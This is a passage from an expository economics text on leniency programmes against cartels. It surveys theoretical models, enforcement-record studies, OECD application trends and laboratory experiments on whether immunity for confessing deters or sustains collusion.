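Both conditions for harm have been plausible in some places. Harrington and Chang cite a 2007 account that the European Commission's cartel directorate had about 60 staff for 50 cases, and a former chief economist there who thought leniency cases took as long as others. Some countries also capped fines at levels that large cartels could easily afford. Chile's maximum was about $25 million per company when it was prosecuting a suspected cartel in a chicken market with annual sales of around $1 billion. The fines on the truck makers were far larger, but in the model a fine's effect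 depends on its size relative to the extra profit from colluding, which is harder to know.

The remedies are higher fines, faster handling of confessions and enough staff to keep pursuing unreported cartels. If leniency cases take very little work, the feedback in the model reverses. Fewer cartels form, so officials have more time for each remaining case and win a larger share of them, which further reduces the number of cartels that form. Harrington and Chang therefore warn governments not to cut an authority's budget just because cartel members are coming forward on their own.

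They also find that a programme with full immunity is sure to help where the authority previously heard of hardly any cartels, because there is little enforcement to displace. That result assumes that the first firm to confess loses nothing by it. A loss of 5 from retaliation would be enough to keep the builders silent if they saw almost no risk of discovery.

### Reporting as a threat

Legislators offer leniency so that accomplices bound by shared guilt will report each other, but it can also help people commit a crime together when they would otherwise not trust each other enough. Buccirossi and Spagnolo show this for one-off deals in which one side has to perform first. The exporter's bribe to the customs clerk is such a deal, and it goes through only because immunity makes the exporter's threat to report believable. The full model also covers where the evidence comes from and why neither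 man backs out.

As in the earlier example, the stamp is worth 200, fines are 100 and the chance of discovery is one in ten. The bribe is now assumed to be 50. A man loses his gains whether he is convicted or reports, but he pays the fine only if he is convicted.

1. The two men deliberately create evidence of the deal, such as a signed note, and each keeps a copy. In the model no court can convict them without such evidence, so they accept a risk of conviction in order to have it.
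2. The exporter pays the clerk 50, which he can't get back whatever happens next.
3. The clerk considers keeping the money and doing nothing. The exporter would then report him, and the clerk would lose the bribe and pay 100.
4. The clerk could report the exporter first, but he would have to give up the bribe and would end with nothing.
5. If he stamps the papers, the exporter stays quiet, since silence is then worth 170 to him. The clerk can expect 35, which is nine chances in ten of keeping the 50, less an average fine of 10. He stamps the papers.

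The exporter can work all this out before he pays the bribe. He expects a profit of 120 after paying it, so he goes ahead. The note is useful to him only as a threat, much like the confession that Schelling's prisoner gives his kidnapper.

The scheme works only if the terms of leniency fall within limits. The fine the exporter pays if he reports must be no more than 10, the average fine he risks by staying silent, or the clerk will not believe his threat. Any reward must also be small enough that neither man prefers reporting to completing the deal. For the exporter, who has already paid the bribe, that limit is 170. The clerk's limit depends on the bribe. If the exporter paid him the largest bribe the deal would allow, he would refuse a reward of up to 143.

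Full immunity without a reward falls well within those limits, but a 40 per cent discount does not, because the exporter would still have to pay 60. Full immunity therefore solves Chen and Harrington's problem but creates this one. Restricting immunity to the clerk would not help, because he could stamp the papers first and threaten to report the exporter if he wasn't paid. Buccirossi and Spagnolo show that splitting the bribe into instalments doesn't change which leniency rules make the deal possible.

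An authority could avoid this problem by keeping the reporter's fine above what he could expect to pay if he stayed silent, but leniency would then be much less effective against long-running cartels. The large reward that Buccirossi and Spagnolo prefer avoids this drawback, and it need only tempt one of the two sides. Higher fines also help, because the accomplices have to keep evidence that could be used against them. In the example, a fine above about 850 on each man would make the bribe unprofitable even if they trusted each other completely.

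The argument applies less clearly to cartels. Firms that fix prices usually act at the same time and over many years, so none of them has to perform first and trust the others to follow. The builders' scheme is closer to the bribe, because a builder who stands aside this year relies on his partner to stand aside next year. With immunity, he could threaten to report a partner who broke the promise. Buccirossi and Spagnolo mention that Spagnolo found a similar effect in procurement auctions.

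They also show that modest leniency can strengthen a repeated deal. Without leniency, a clerk who takes a bribe every month could cheat by keeping the latest payment and not returning the favour. With leniency, if he expects the exporter to report him for this, his best way to cheat is to report first, which means giving up the payment. Cheating then earns him less, so the deal is easier to sustain.

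The theory requires accomplices who are cool-headed enough to create evidence against themselves and who trust the authorities to honour the promise of immunity. The American duty to report promptly may also hinder the scheme, because a company that had kept evidence in reserve for a year would struggle to show that it had reported the offence as soon as it discovered it. Accomplices who can threaten violence don't need the scheme, but some who now pay for protection might find it cheaper. Buccirossi and Spagnolo give the example of Sicilian cartels that relied on the mafia to enforce their agreements. The members could, in principle, have threatened to report one another instead.

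### Confessing against a rival, or by turns

A firm might confess mainly to damage its competitors. MAN's confession, whatever its motives, left the other truck makers with billions of euros in fines. Suppose one of the builders expects a fine of 100 on his partner to bring him future contracts worth 20. Spite or ambition then works just like the reward of 20 in the earlier example and makes the cartel less stable. A firm that expects this from its partners also has good reason not to join. The greater danger is that the applicant may exaggerate his rivals' part in the cartel to the authorities, since he gains by doing so.

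Taking turns to confess would be more useful to a cartel. Collude and Reveal comes close to this, since the firms confess together and then resume colluding. Under first-in immunity, the builders could agree that one would report their arrangement in the north of the county and the other their arrangement in the south. Each would escape one fine and pay the other, an average of 50 per arrangement. That is much worse than the average of 10 they risk by staying silent, so the plan makes sense only if they think the authorities are more likely than not to convict them anyway. If the second to confess gets 40 per cent off, the average falls to 30, and the plan makes sense once the chance of conviction passes 30 per cent. An investigation already under way could easily raise it that far.

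The builders would also have to trust each other to keep to the order. The builder whose turn it was to pay could save 100 by reporting first, and would refrain only if he expected to earn more from future rounds. The plan becomes less attractive with more members, because each pays several fines for every one he avoids.

One remedy is to refuse immunity to a firm that has already had it. Under Type B, American prosecutors can count an applicant's criminal history against it. But in a group of two, a strict ban would weaken the race to report, as the rule against ringleaders does. A heavier fine for repeat offenders avoids this problem. If the builder who reports second had to pay 200, taking turns would cost each builder an average of 100 per arrangement, and either could still get immunity by reporting first.

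## What enforcement records show about cartels

Official records list only discovered cartels, but whether leniency breaks up more cartels than it protects depends on the undiscovered ones too. The number discovered in a year depends on how many exist and on the chance that the authorities find each one. The authorities would discover 10 cartels if there were 100 and they found one in ten, or if there were 50 and they found one in five. A rise in cases after a country introduces leniency may therefore mean that the authorities have become better at finding cartels, or that more firms are forming them.

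### Reading the rise and fall in cases

Miller (2009), in *Strategic Leniency and Cartel Enforcement*, partly gets around the problem by examining how the number of discoveries changes over time. If leniency improves detection, discoveries should jump at first, because the authorities have a stock of old cartels to find. Discoveries should then fall as that stock shrinks, and fall further if firms form fewer new cartels.

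Suppose that 20 cartels form each year, and that each year the authorities discover a tenth of existing cartels and another tenth collapse unnoticed. The number of cartels then settles at 100, and the authorities discover 10 a year. The table shows three ways this might change.

| | Discoveries in the first year | Discoveries in the fifth year | Discoveries in the long run | Cartels in the long run |
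|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection doubles, and as many cartels form as before | 20 | 15 | 13 | 67 |
| Detection doubles, and half as many cartels form | 20 | 10 | 7 | 33 |
| Detection stays the same, and 30 cartels form each year | 10 | 13 | 15 | 150 |

In the long run, the authorities discover 13 cartels a year in the first row and 15 in the last, although the last has more than twice as many cartels. The two rows can be distinguished by their early years. A sudden jump in discoveries suggests better detection, and a later fall below the original 10 a year suggests deterrence, because better detection alone would keep discoveries above 10.

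Miller applied this reasoning to the American reform of 1993, using every indictment and similar criminal charge against a cartel over 20 years. *Price-Fixing Hits Home* (Levenstein and Suslow, 2015) puts his sample at 222 indictments between 1985 and 2005. *Short and Long Run Effects of Leniency Programs on Cartel Stability* (Borrell, García and colleagues, 2024) reports that discoveries peaked after the reform and then fell back to their earlier level. Miller concluded that the pattern was consistent with both better detection and stronger deterrence.

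A return of discoveries to the old level is weaker evidence of deterrence than a fall below it, because it indicates deterrence only if detection has improved permanently. In the example, if detection has doubled for good, discoveries return to 10 only if the number of new cartels drops from 20 a year to 15. But if the offer of immunity exposes old cartels in its first year and detection then goes back to one in ten, discoveries would be 20 that year, 9 the next, and would then climb slowly back to 10, even though the programme had deterred nobody.

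Miller's inference also depends on nothing else having changed at about the same time. But Levenstein and Suslow report that the Department of Justice began prosecuting international cartels around 1991, shortly before it rewrote its leniency rules. With only one reform in one country, there is no comparison that could separate the effects of the two changes. Zhou (2011), in *Evaluating Leniency with Missing Information on Undetected Cartels*, points out that Miller's model also takes the rates at which cartels form and collapse as given. The model can show that those rates changed, but it doesn't explain the firms' decisions.

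### Detection

The records show no such jump after the first European programme began in 1996. *Corporate Leniency Programs for Antitrust* (Hinloopen, Onderstal and Soetevent, 2023) reviews a 2009 study by Brenner of 61 cartels that the European Commission fined between 1990 and 2003. Brenner compared cases from before and after the programme began and found no evidence that the Commission detected more cartels afterwards.

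Brenner's sample is small and ends early. In another study, *The Dynamics of Leniency Application and the Knock-on Effect of Cartel Enforcement*, Zhou (2016) calculates that European cartel investigations lasted 3.8 years on average. A company that confessed in 2001 would therefore typically have waited until about 2005 for a decision, too late for Brenner to count the case.

The first programme may also have offered too little. The Commission began granting automatic immunity only in February 2002, to the first company to report a cartel before an investigation had opened. Zhou found that between July 1996 and February 2002, a company had come forward before the investigation in only 24 per cent of the cartels the Commission detected. The share nearly tripled afterwards, and the increase remained when he allowed for economic conditions and companies' earlier convictions. The United States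 had much the same experience with its 1993 reform.

A confession shows how the authorities learned of a cartel, but they might have found the cartel anyway. Applications could also be replacing other sources of information. Borrell and colleagues count 104 European cases that fell under the leniency programme, 75 of which began with an application. In Spain, 23 of 27 did. Chang and Harrington worried about such heavy reliance on confessions, but these counts don't measure how many unreported cartels officials stopped looking for.

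Evidence from many countries is a better test, because governments introduced leniency at different times between 1990 and 2012, and countries that had it can be compared with those that did not yet. Dong, Massa and Žaldokas (2014) made this comparison in *Busted! Now What?* and found that authorities convicted more cartels after a leniency law passed. A worldwide recession or boom is unlikely to explain the increase, since it would affect early and late adopters alike. But a government that introduces leniency may raise fines or hire more investigators at the same time, which could also increase convictions.

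Leniency might also give the authorities better evidence about the cartels they find. Brenner found that fines rose after 1996 and that investigations became a year and a half shorter on average. Borrell and colleagues confirmed that fines rose, even after subtracting the discounts for cooperation, but they found weak evidence that investigations became longer. They suggested this was because officials had more evidence to work through. If so, confessions have not saved officials as much time as Motta and Polo hoped.

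### The break-up of existing cartels

Several researchers have used the lifespan of discovered cartels to judge whether leniency breaks them up. The idea comes from a 2009 paper in which Harrington and Chang modelled how cartels form and collapse. In their model, better detection at first raises the average lifespan of discovered cartels.

When a new leniency programme raises the risk of detection, the average duration of discovered cartels rises at first, because the least stable cartels collapse at once and the authorities are unlikely to hear of them. Suppose half of all cartels would normally last two years and half ten years. If the programme ends the two-year cartels, the authorities find only the ten-year ones, and the average rises from six years to ten. Later the more stable cartels also start to break up sooner, and the average falls.

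Neither Brenner nor De, who studied European cartels in 2010, found the initial rise. Zhou objected that De estimated a single effect of leniency for all years, so a rise and a later fall could cancel out. Zhou also saw no theoretical basis for Brenner's choice of the programme's first three years as the short run.

Zhou used cartels that formed before a leniency programme started and ended afterwards to measure its short-run effect, and cartels that formed under it to measure its long-run effect. Among 126 cartels that the European Commission discovered between December 1985 and December 2011, he found a large, statistically significant increase in duration just after the 2002 reform. His evidence that duration later fell is much weaker, because only five of these cartels had formed since the reform. He therefore added American data, which included 40 cartels that had formed after the 1993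 reform in the United States.

Borrell and colleagues had more data and a comparison group. They collected 151 cases that the European Commission decided between 1969 and 2018 and 92 that the Spanish authority decided between 1995 and 2018. Spain introduced leniency for purely national cartels in 2008, twelve years after the Commission did so for cartels that affected trade between member states. The researchers could therefore compare changes in the two groups, assuming that the two would otherwise have moved in parallel. They estimate that the duration of discovered cartels rose by about 98 per cent in the short run and fell by about 57 per cent in the long run.

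These are the clearest estimates so far, but sorting cartels by date can produce part of the pattern by itself. Cartels active on the day a programme starts tend to be long-lived, just as most patients in a hospital ward on a given day may be long-stay patients even if most admissions are short. Zhou's method is less exposed to this bias than a comparison of average durations, because it compares cartels that have already lasted equally long. Using a second jurisdiction removes the bias only if the researchers sort its cartels by the same date.

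The evidence for the long-run fall has a similar weakness. A Spanish cartel that formed under leniency and appears in data ending in 2018 must have lasted less than about ten years. Longer-lived cartels from the same period may still have been operating or under investigation then.

American evidence over a longer period suggests otherwise. Levenstein and Suslow gathered records of 524 cartels that the Department of Justice prosecuted between 1961 and 2013. They estimated the yearly chance of breakup for 247 of them, leaving out bid-rigging cases because the records often gave the date of a single auction instead of the length of the conspiracy. The stronger leniency policy of 1993 had no detectable effect on that chance, but higher real interest rates raised it, which fits the theory that cartels need patient members.

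Levenstein and Suslow suggest that leniency's success in some cases drew officials away from others. In the 1970s and 1980s, prosecutors broke up many local cartels of small firms, for example in road building. After 1993 they more often pursued large multinational companies, and active investigation may have uncovered fewer local cartels. Builders like the two in the earlier example could then have become safer while members of international cartels faced more danger. Chang and Harrington predicted this displacement, but Levenstein and Suslow infer it from the kinds of cases prosecutors brought. Their data don't record why any cartel ended or how the authorities discovered it.

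The studies therefore provide moderate evidence that leniency broke up some existing European cartels, and little evidence that it made American cartels end sooner overall. The European studies are also not fully independent, because they draw on many of the same Commission decisions. Hinloopen and colleagues note that the Commission has no fixed rule about which details to publish, so a change in reporting could be mistaken for a change in cartels.

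### Deterrence

Borrell and colleagues interpret the long-run fall in cartel duration as a sign that leniency discourages new cartels, but shorter-lived cartels are not necessarily rarer. If every cartel lasted half as long and twice as many formed each year, the same number would be operating at any time. Borrell and colleagues also acknowledge that they cannot tell whether leniency has made undetected cartels more stable, a possibility that Chen and Harrington's theory allows.

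Levenstein and Suslow tried to measure cartel formation directly by counting how many cartels in their records began each year in each broad industry. Fewer began after 1993, but the difference was not statistically significant. The count is also bound to be too low for recent years. Cartels in their data lasted between five and six years on average, so many that formed shortly before 2013 had probably not been discovered yet. The recorded number of new cartels would therefore fall towards the end of the period even if firms were forming them as often as before.

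Studies of prices and competition avoid this problem, because an undetected cartel still affects what its customers pay. Klein's *Cartel destabilization and leniency programs* studies the intensity of competition in industries across the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Simply comparing countries with and without leniency could mislead, since a government may introduce it because competition is weak. Klein therefore used instrumental variables, which are factors that affect whether a country adopts leniency but do not otherwise affect competition. He found that leniency increased the intensity of competition.

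That result depends on the assumption that the instrument has no other influence, which is hard to check. For example, a government that introduces leniency may also be opening its markets to imports or deregulating industries, and either would make firms compete harder without breaking up any cartel.

*The effects of global leniency programs on margins and mergers* (Dong, Massa and Zaldokas, 2019), the published version of the study, examined gross margins, the share of revenue left after the direct cost of producing the goods. A firm's margin should shrink if its cartel collapses and it has to lower its prices. Using the same differences in the timing of leniency laws between 1990 and 2012, the paper found that the margins of affected firms fell. This is better evidence that customers benefited than a count of convictions is, because it doesn't depend on anyone discovering the cartels.

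The study still doesn't isolate deterrence. Margins would fall if old cartels broke up, if firms stopped forming new ones, or if surviving cartels charged less to avoid attention. They would also fall if other reforms that came with the leniency laws increased competition. But the study does make it less likely that leniency helped cartels more than it hurt them, since margins would then probably have risen.

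Dong and colleagues found that firms also responded to leniency with more mergers. These mergers took away some of the benefit to customers. A cartel's members can't lawfully agree on prices, but if they merge they become one firm, which can set its own prices and has no partner who might report it. In their earlier paper, Dong and colleagues found more horizontal acquisitions, in which one competitor buys another, but little sign that firms formed more strategic alliances. Firms may have bought rivals as a safer substitute for conspiring with them.

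The mergers hurt the firms that bought from the merging companies. Zaldokas's evidence in *How Effective Were Leniency Programs Globally?* is that these customers' share prices fell. He concludes that action against cartels may work only if governments also review mergers strictly.

*The Dynamics of Mergers among (Ex)Co-Conspirators in the Shadow of Cartel Enforcement* (Marx and Zhou, 2018) found a similar pattern among known cartel members in 28 years of Commission decisions. The European leniency programme appeared to speed up mergers between them, and they merged at a much higher rate after their cartel ended. But these mergers were concentrated in a few industries and usually involved a minority of a cartel's members, so they can't explain what happened to most cartels. Hinloopen and colleagues also cite evidence that firms bought more minority stakes in domestic rivals where leniency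 was effective. A firm that owns part of a competitor loses money when that competitor pays a fine, which may make it slower to report.

### When applications arrive

Most leniency applications do not arrive early and close together, the pattern one would expect if cartel members raced to report. Zhou collected 338 applications from Commission decisions on 127 cartels between 1996 and 2014. Companies made 184 of them, or 54 per cent, after an investigation had begun. Within a cartel, successive applications were about 32 weeks apart on average, with a median of about 16 weeks. For the United States, Zhou cites an estimate by Marx, Mezzetti and Marshall that 80 to 90 per cent of applications came after the Department of Justice had started investigating.

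Gärtner and Zhou (2012), in *Delays in Leniency Application*, studied 16 years of Commission decisions and found that members often applied for leniency long after their cartel had collapsed. This agrees with Harrington and Chang's point that members of a working cartel seldom apply.

The gaps between applications are weaker evidence against a race to confess than they seem. Once one company has secured immunity, the others can hope only for a discount, so they have less reason to hurry. If all the members of a cartel were preparing to confess and the others slowed down after one applied, the record would look the same as if they had not considered confessing until then.

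Zhou found that the start of an investigation, marked by a surprise inspection called a dawn raid, did not change the rate of leniency applications in the same market. This is harder to reconcile with a race to report. In the earlier example of the two builders, a higher chance of conviction made each more willing to report, so a raid should prompt a rush of applications from the companies involved. The terms on offer may partly explain the result, because the automatic immunity of 2002 applied only before an investigation, and later applicants depended on the Commission's discretion for a smaller fine.

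Raids did lead to applications in other markets. Zhou looked separately at 176 applications from cartels with overlapping membership. In 78 of them, the company applied within six months of a raid on another cartel that shared at least one member with the one it reported. Such a company has good reason to hurry, because investigators may find evidence of the second cartel in the seized files, or a partner may confess to it while full immunity is still available.

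This happened without American-style Leniency Plus and Penalty Plus, since the Commission has no rules linking leniency in one market to confessions in another. Zhou notes that in Marx, Mezzetti and Marshall's theory, a programme with Penalty Plus can even reduce leniency applications in the later markets. His data can't test that directly, but they suggest that fear of what investigators will find next can be enough to make companies report.

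Two other patterns match the theory of a race fairly well. Hinloopen and colleagues describe a study by Jiménez, Ojeda-Cabral and Ordóñez-de-Haro of the 132 cartels that the Commission penalised between 1996 and 2020. Cartels were more likely to report themselves when the expected fines were higher and when their members were more varied. A larger fine also made reporting more attractive in the builders' example, and partners with less in common may well trust each other less. But higher expected fines made ringleaders less likely to report.

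In a study of cases from 1996 to 2014, also described by Hinloopen and colleagues, Marvão found that the first companies to report received generous reductions, but that repeat offenders received larger reductions than others. Companies may be learning to use the programme to their advantage, perhaps by keeping better evidence or applying sooner. The result suggests that previous offences have not been much of an obstacle to leniency in Europe, though it does not show that companies agree to take turns reporting.

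### Fewer applications since 2015

*The Future of Effective Leniency Programmes* (OECD, 2023) reports that leniency applications in OECD jurisdictions fell by 58 per cent between 2015 and 2021. Applications then recovered for a time. The OECD (2025) counted 383 in 2023, the most since 2016, in a wider database of 69 jurisdictions that includes non-OECD countries.

A later OECD review, *A Decade of OECD Competition Trends, Data and Insights*, extends the figures to 2024, when applications fell again, by 20 per cent. The OECD series covers 46 jurisdictions that supplied figures for the whole period and excludes the United States. The table gives the yearly changes and, in the last column, the level of applications they imply, with 2015 set at 100.

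| Year | Change on the previous year | Level (2015 = 100) |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | – | 100 |
| 2016 | −17% | 83 |
| 2017 | −10% | 75 |
| 2018 | +5% | 78 |
| 2019 | −14% | 67 |
| 2020 | −46% | 36 |
| 2021 | +12% | 41 |
| 2022 | +23% | 50 |
| 2023 | +58% | 79 |
| 2024 | −20% | 63 |

The worst year for leniency applications was 2020, when the Covid-19 pandemic stopped many inspections. Dawn raids fell by 64 per cent that year, and companies may have seen less need to confess while investigators could not easily carry out raids. But applications had fallen by about a third before the pandemic, and in 2024 they were still more than a third below their 2015 level. Ten more jurisdictions in the OECD's database introduced leniency programmes over the decade, which by itself should have increased the total.

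One explanation is that leniency has worked, so fewer companies have cartels to confess. A new programme may bring in a backlog of old cartels and then run out of them, as in Miller's account. Large fines may also have deterred firms from forming new cartels, and the OECD points out that the decline followed some of the biggest penalties ever imposed, including those on the truck makers.

The less hopeful explanation is that confessing has become less attractive. The OECD suggests that authorities may have relied so heavily on leniency that they neglected other ways of finding cartels, which would leave members with less to fear from staying silent. Companies may also expect larger claims for civil damages, and cooperating with an authority has become more expensive as cartels have grown more complex. Marvão and Spagnolo, cited by Hinloopen and colleagues, think the European Commission has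 weakened the reason to report first by giving discounts to too many members of the same cartel.

The other enforcement figures are inconclusive. Cartel investigations fell by around a third over the decade, which could be because there were fewer cartels or because fewer companies were reporting them. A lack of money probably wasn't the cause, since the authorities' budgets generally grew, but officials may have spent more of their time on mergers and studies of digital markets.

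The later rise in applications is just as ambiguous. If the programme in the example at the start of this section had cut the number of cartels to 33 and then lost half its power to detect them, discoveries would halve at once and then climb as undetected cartels accumulated. The actual figures roughly follow that pattern, with a large fall up to 2020 and a rise until 2023. The pandemic is probably a simpler explanation for the fall, and companies that put off confessing during it may account for much of the rise.

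Figures for 2025 are available only for cases, not applications. The law firm A&O Shearman's *Strengthening investigative powers signifies a continued appetite for enforcement* counts 26 decisions in immunity or leniency cases, up from 21 in 2024, but companies will have made many of the underlying applications years earlier. The firm's *Global antitrust enforcement report* (2026) attributes 11 per cent of enforcement actions in 2025 to a leniency applicant, 32 per cent to complaints and 25 per cent to the authorities' own initiative, and gives no known origin for another 29 per cent. The report also covers conduct such as abuse of dominance, to which leniency generally doesn't apply, so applicants probably account for a larger share of cartel cases than of the total.

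## What laboratory markets show about cartels

In a laboratory market, students play firms and economists record every agreement to discuss prices, so they can count every cartel, including those that nobody reports. They can also change one rule at a time, which no government does.

### A session

*Fines, Leniency and Rewards in Antitrust* (Bigoni, Fridolfsson and colleagues, 2008) reports such an experiment with 390 participants in Stockholm and Rome. Each participant sat at a computer with printed instructions and a table of profits, practised for five rounds, then played against an anonymous partner who ran the only other firm in the market. Each round had six steps.

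1. The computer asked both players whether they wanted to discuss prices. If both agreed, they had formed a cartel and risked a fine.
2. They had 30 seconds to exchange minimum acceptable prices between 0 and 12. They could send no other messages, and the agreed price bound nobody.
3. Each player set his price. If both charged 3, the competitive price, each earned 100 points. If both charged 9, each earned 180. If one agreed on 9 but charged 7, he earned 296 and his partner 20.
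4. Each could report the cartel secretly, before seeing the other's price.
5. The computer showed both prices. If nobody had reported yet, either player could do so now.
6. If nobody reported, the authority had a one in ten chance of discovering the cartel and fining each member 200 points.

A cartel remained liable until somebody reported it or the authority found it, even if its members stopped talking. After each round there was a 15 per cent chance that everyone would get a new partner, which also cancelled any old liability.

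The secret report lets a player undercut its partners and confess before they notice, as a real firm can. Earlier experiments let players report only after they had seen the market price.

Each group of participants played under one of four sets of rules. Under the first, cartels were legal. With fines only, a player who reported and his partner both paid the full fine. With immunity, a player who reported alone paid nothing, and if both reported at the same step, each paid half the fine. With a reward, a player who reported alone also collected his partner's fine.

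### Fewer cartels

| | No law | Fines only | Immunity | Immunity and reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs forming a cartel, when not already in one | 72% | 32% | 18% | 22% |
| Rounds in which a cartel existed | 96% | 58% | 26% | 23% |
| Rounds with a cartel in which a member reported it | – | 9% | 51% | 94% |
| Average price in cartels | 4.97 | 6.14 | 7.02 | 5.34 |
| Average price in all markets | 4.92 | 5.35 | 4.85 | 3.97 |

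Fines reduced the number of cartels, and immunity reduced it much further. Cartels also ended sooner under immunity. The chance that a cartel would end in any round, either because it was reported or because the authority discovered it, was about 18 per cent under fines only and about 56 per cent under immunity.

Convicted pairs were also slower to offend again under immunity. With fines only, close to 40 per cent of convicted cartels formed again immediately. Bigoni and colleagues attribute the difference to how the cartels ended. When the authority catches two players, they have no reason to blame each other, but under immunity most convictions followed a betrayal.

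Hinloopen and Soetevent (2008), in *Laboratory Evidence on the Effectiveness of Corporate Leniency Programs*, found an even stronger effect in Amsterdam. They put participants into 52 groups of three, who stayed together for at least 20 rounds and chose prices between 101 and 110. The player with the lowest price took the whole market. One set of groups could not discuss prices, and another could discuss them freely. In a third set, groups that talked ran a 15 per cent risk of a fine worth a tenth of that round's revenue. The last set added leniency, so the first player to report paid no fine and the second paid half.

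Groups formed cartels in 47 per cent of rounds when they could talk without risking a fine, 27 per cent when they risked a fine, and 13 per cent under leniency. Somebody undercut the agreed price in 97 per cent of the leniency cartels, and somebody reported in 78 per cent. None of the leniency cartels lasted more than one round. Prices were above the competitive level in 60 per cent of rounds without fines, 50 per cent with fines, and 16 per cent under leniency.

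These participants were not noticeably less willing to talk under leniency than under fines alone. But a cartel needed all three members to agree, so a single cautious player could prevent one, and about a tenth of participants under leniency refused in every round.

Both teams built on Apesteguia, Dufwenberg and Selten (2007), whose groups of three could talk for ten minutes but played only one round. Those three researchers compared a market without communication with three in which players could talk, one with fines of a tenth of revenue, one with leniency, and one with leniency and a bonus. Bigoni and colleagues report that leniency deterred cartels compared with fines alone, though prices were higher with enforcement than without it. Hinloopen and Soetevent think a single round probably exaggerates the benefits of leniency, because a player who betrays his partners never faces them again.

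### Higher prices in the cartels that remain

In the Stockholm and Rome experiment, cartels charged an average of 7.02 under immunity and 4.97 without a law. Part of this gap comes from how the experimenters counted cartel prices. A player who cheated under immunity usually also reported the cartel, which ended it, so the price war that followed did not count towards cartel prices, whereas under the other rules it often did.

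The first round in which a pair talked gives a fairer comparison. In that round, cartels charged 5.93 without a law, 6.99 with fines only and 6.66 with immunity. Immunity therefore seems to have raised cartel prices compared with no law, but not compared with fines only. In Amsterdam, cartels under leniency charged less than the others, though the difference was not statistically significant.

Some of the increase occurred because enforcement deterred players who joined a cartel only to cheat. Without a law, 27 per cent of players charged 4 or less in their first round in a cartel, compared with about 17 per cent under immunity. But the remaining players also charged more when they risked a fine, so fear of the consequences of cheating probably contributed too.

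With fines only, players used reporting to take revenge. Players whose partners had cheated them reported the cartel in 29 per cent of cases, although doing so cost them 200 points. In an extra session without the option to report, the average cartel price was 3.55, compared with 5.03 in the equivalent session with it. In another version, nobody met the same partner twice, so players could not benefit later from punishing a cheat. Cheated players still reported in 32 per cent of cases.

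These results count against Buccirossi and Spagnolo's assumption that a cheated accomplice will never report at his own expense. But cheated players seem less willing to report out of anger when the fine is higher. In later sessions with a fine of 1,000 instead of 200, they reported in 13 per cent of cases when the authority could not discover cartels itself, and in 3 per cent when it had a small chance of doing so.

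Under immunity, players who cheated usually reported first, so their partners could not use a report to punish them but could still refuse to cooperate again. Players who had colluded for at least one round and then cheated earned about 119 points a round afterwards under immunity, compared with about 160 under fines only. A player who expects this has good reason to keep his word, so immunity can strengthen a cartel whose members already trust each other.

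Prices across all markets were about the same under immunity as without a law, because there were fewer cartels but they charged higher prices. Immunity lowered prices compared with fines alone, which is the more useful comparison for most governments because they already fine cartels.

### Fear of the authority and fear of a partner

Immunity could deter a cartel because its members expect the authority to catch them or because they expect a partner to betray them. Bigoni, Fridolfsson and colleagues (2011), in *Trust, Leniency and Deterrence*, separated these two explanations by setting the authority's chance of discovering a cartel to zero in some sessions, so that players could be fined only if somebody reported. They ran four new sessions in Rome with fines of 1,000 points and compared them with four from the earlier experiment.

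The researchers also calculated how much players needed to trust each other. Suppose two players agree on a price of 9, anyone who cheats charges 7, and cheating ends their cooperation for good. If a player's partner is loyal, he earns 1,200 points over the expected length of the match by keeping the agreement and 863 by cheating, so he earns 337 more by being loyal. If his partner cheats, he earns 20 by being loyal and 171 by cheating too, so he earns 151 less by being loyal. He should keep the agreement if he thinks his partner is at least 31 per cent likely to be loyal, which is 151/(151 + 337).

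With immunity for reporting, a fine of 1,000 and no chance of discovery unless someone reports, a loyal player whose partner cheats and reports must pay 1,000, whereas he would have paid 500 if he had cheated and reported too. Staying loyal to a cheat therefore costs him 651, including the extra 500 in fines, so he needs to be at least 66 per cent sure that his partner will stay loyal. With fines but no immunity, the figure stays at 31 per cent, because in this calculation nobody reports, and cheating doesn't change a player's risk of discovery.

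The table gives approximate results. The last column applies the same calculation to each set of rules.

| Rules | Fine | Chance of discovery | Decisions in favour of discussing prices | Trust needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No law | None | None | 78% | 31% |
| Fines only | 1,000 | None | 54% | 31% |
| Fines only | 1,000 | 2% | 38% | 31% |
| Fines only | 200 | 10% | 59% | 31% |
| Immunity | 1,000 | None | 28% | 66% |
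| Immunity | 1,000 | 2% | 25% | 75% |
| Immunity | 200 | 10% | 34% | 50% |

When the authority could not discover anything, players chose to talk in 54 per cent of cases under fines only and 28 per cent under immunity. Fear of betrayal most likely explains the difference. Players had good reason for that fear, because in the immunity session without discovery, every player who undercut an agreed price also secretly reported the cartel. Fear of the authority cannot explain the difference, and neither can the wording of the instructions, since both groups had read that cartels were illegal. That wording may explain why fines that nobody was likely to impose deterred anyone at all.

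Raising the chance of discovery from zero to 2 per cent reduced the willingness to talk by 16 percentage points under fines alone. When immunity was available, the reduction was 3 points and not statistically significant. Bigoni and colleagues conclude that a heavy fine matters more than frequent detection once immunity is available, and suggest that authorities might move resources away from detection.

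Other figures from the same sessions are evidence against so strong a conclusion. Under immunity, the small chance of discovery reduced the share of pairs that actually talked from 9 to 4 per cent and the average price across all markets from 4.70 to 3.77. The price of 4.70, with no chance of discovery, was higher than the 4.27 that players charged when cartels were legal. Each set of rules also had only one session of 32 students, who kept meeting one another, so a few early betrayals could have affected everyone's later choices.

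The distinction is especially important for groups whose members trust each other. If the authority cannot discover a cartel on its own, immunity deters only players who doubt their partners. A heavier fine raises the level of trust that players need to collude, but never to certainty. Even a fine of 10,000 points would raise it only to 94 per cent, and two builders who have known each other since school may well trust each other more than that. To deter them, the authority would have to discover cartels that nobody reports or make reporting more profitable than silence.

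Players who can talk freely may also build enough trust to resist an offer of immunity. Anonymous students who can exchange only numbers cannot reassure each other, make promises or threaten to end the relationship. In *The leniency rule revisited*, Andres and colleagues let participants communicate openly and paid another participant to act as the authority and judge what they had said and the prices they had charged. Leniency had no effect on cartel formation. Dijkstra and colleagues (2021) also found that leniency deterred cartels no more than ordinary enforcement did when participants could talk freely. Real conspirators talk freely too, so these results cast serious doubt on how well the earlier findings apply to them.

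### Excluding the ringleader

American rules deny immunity to a clear ringleader, and economists disagree about whether this helps. *Could denying leniency to cartel ringleaders create trust among cartel members?* (Clemens and Rau, 2019) presents both arguments. The exclusion may prevent cartels because no firm wants to organise one and lose its chance of immunity. But it also leaves fewer members who could report in exchange for immunity, and the others can trust an organiser who has nothing to gain by reporting them.

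Bigoni and colleagues tried the exclusion in one session with 32 participants. It did not change how many cartels formed, but prices rose. As they acknowledge, the test was biased against the rule, because in a group of two the exclusion removes the race to report.

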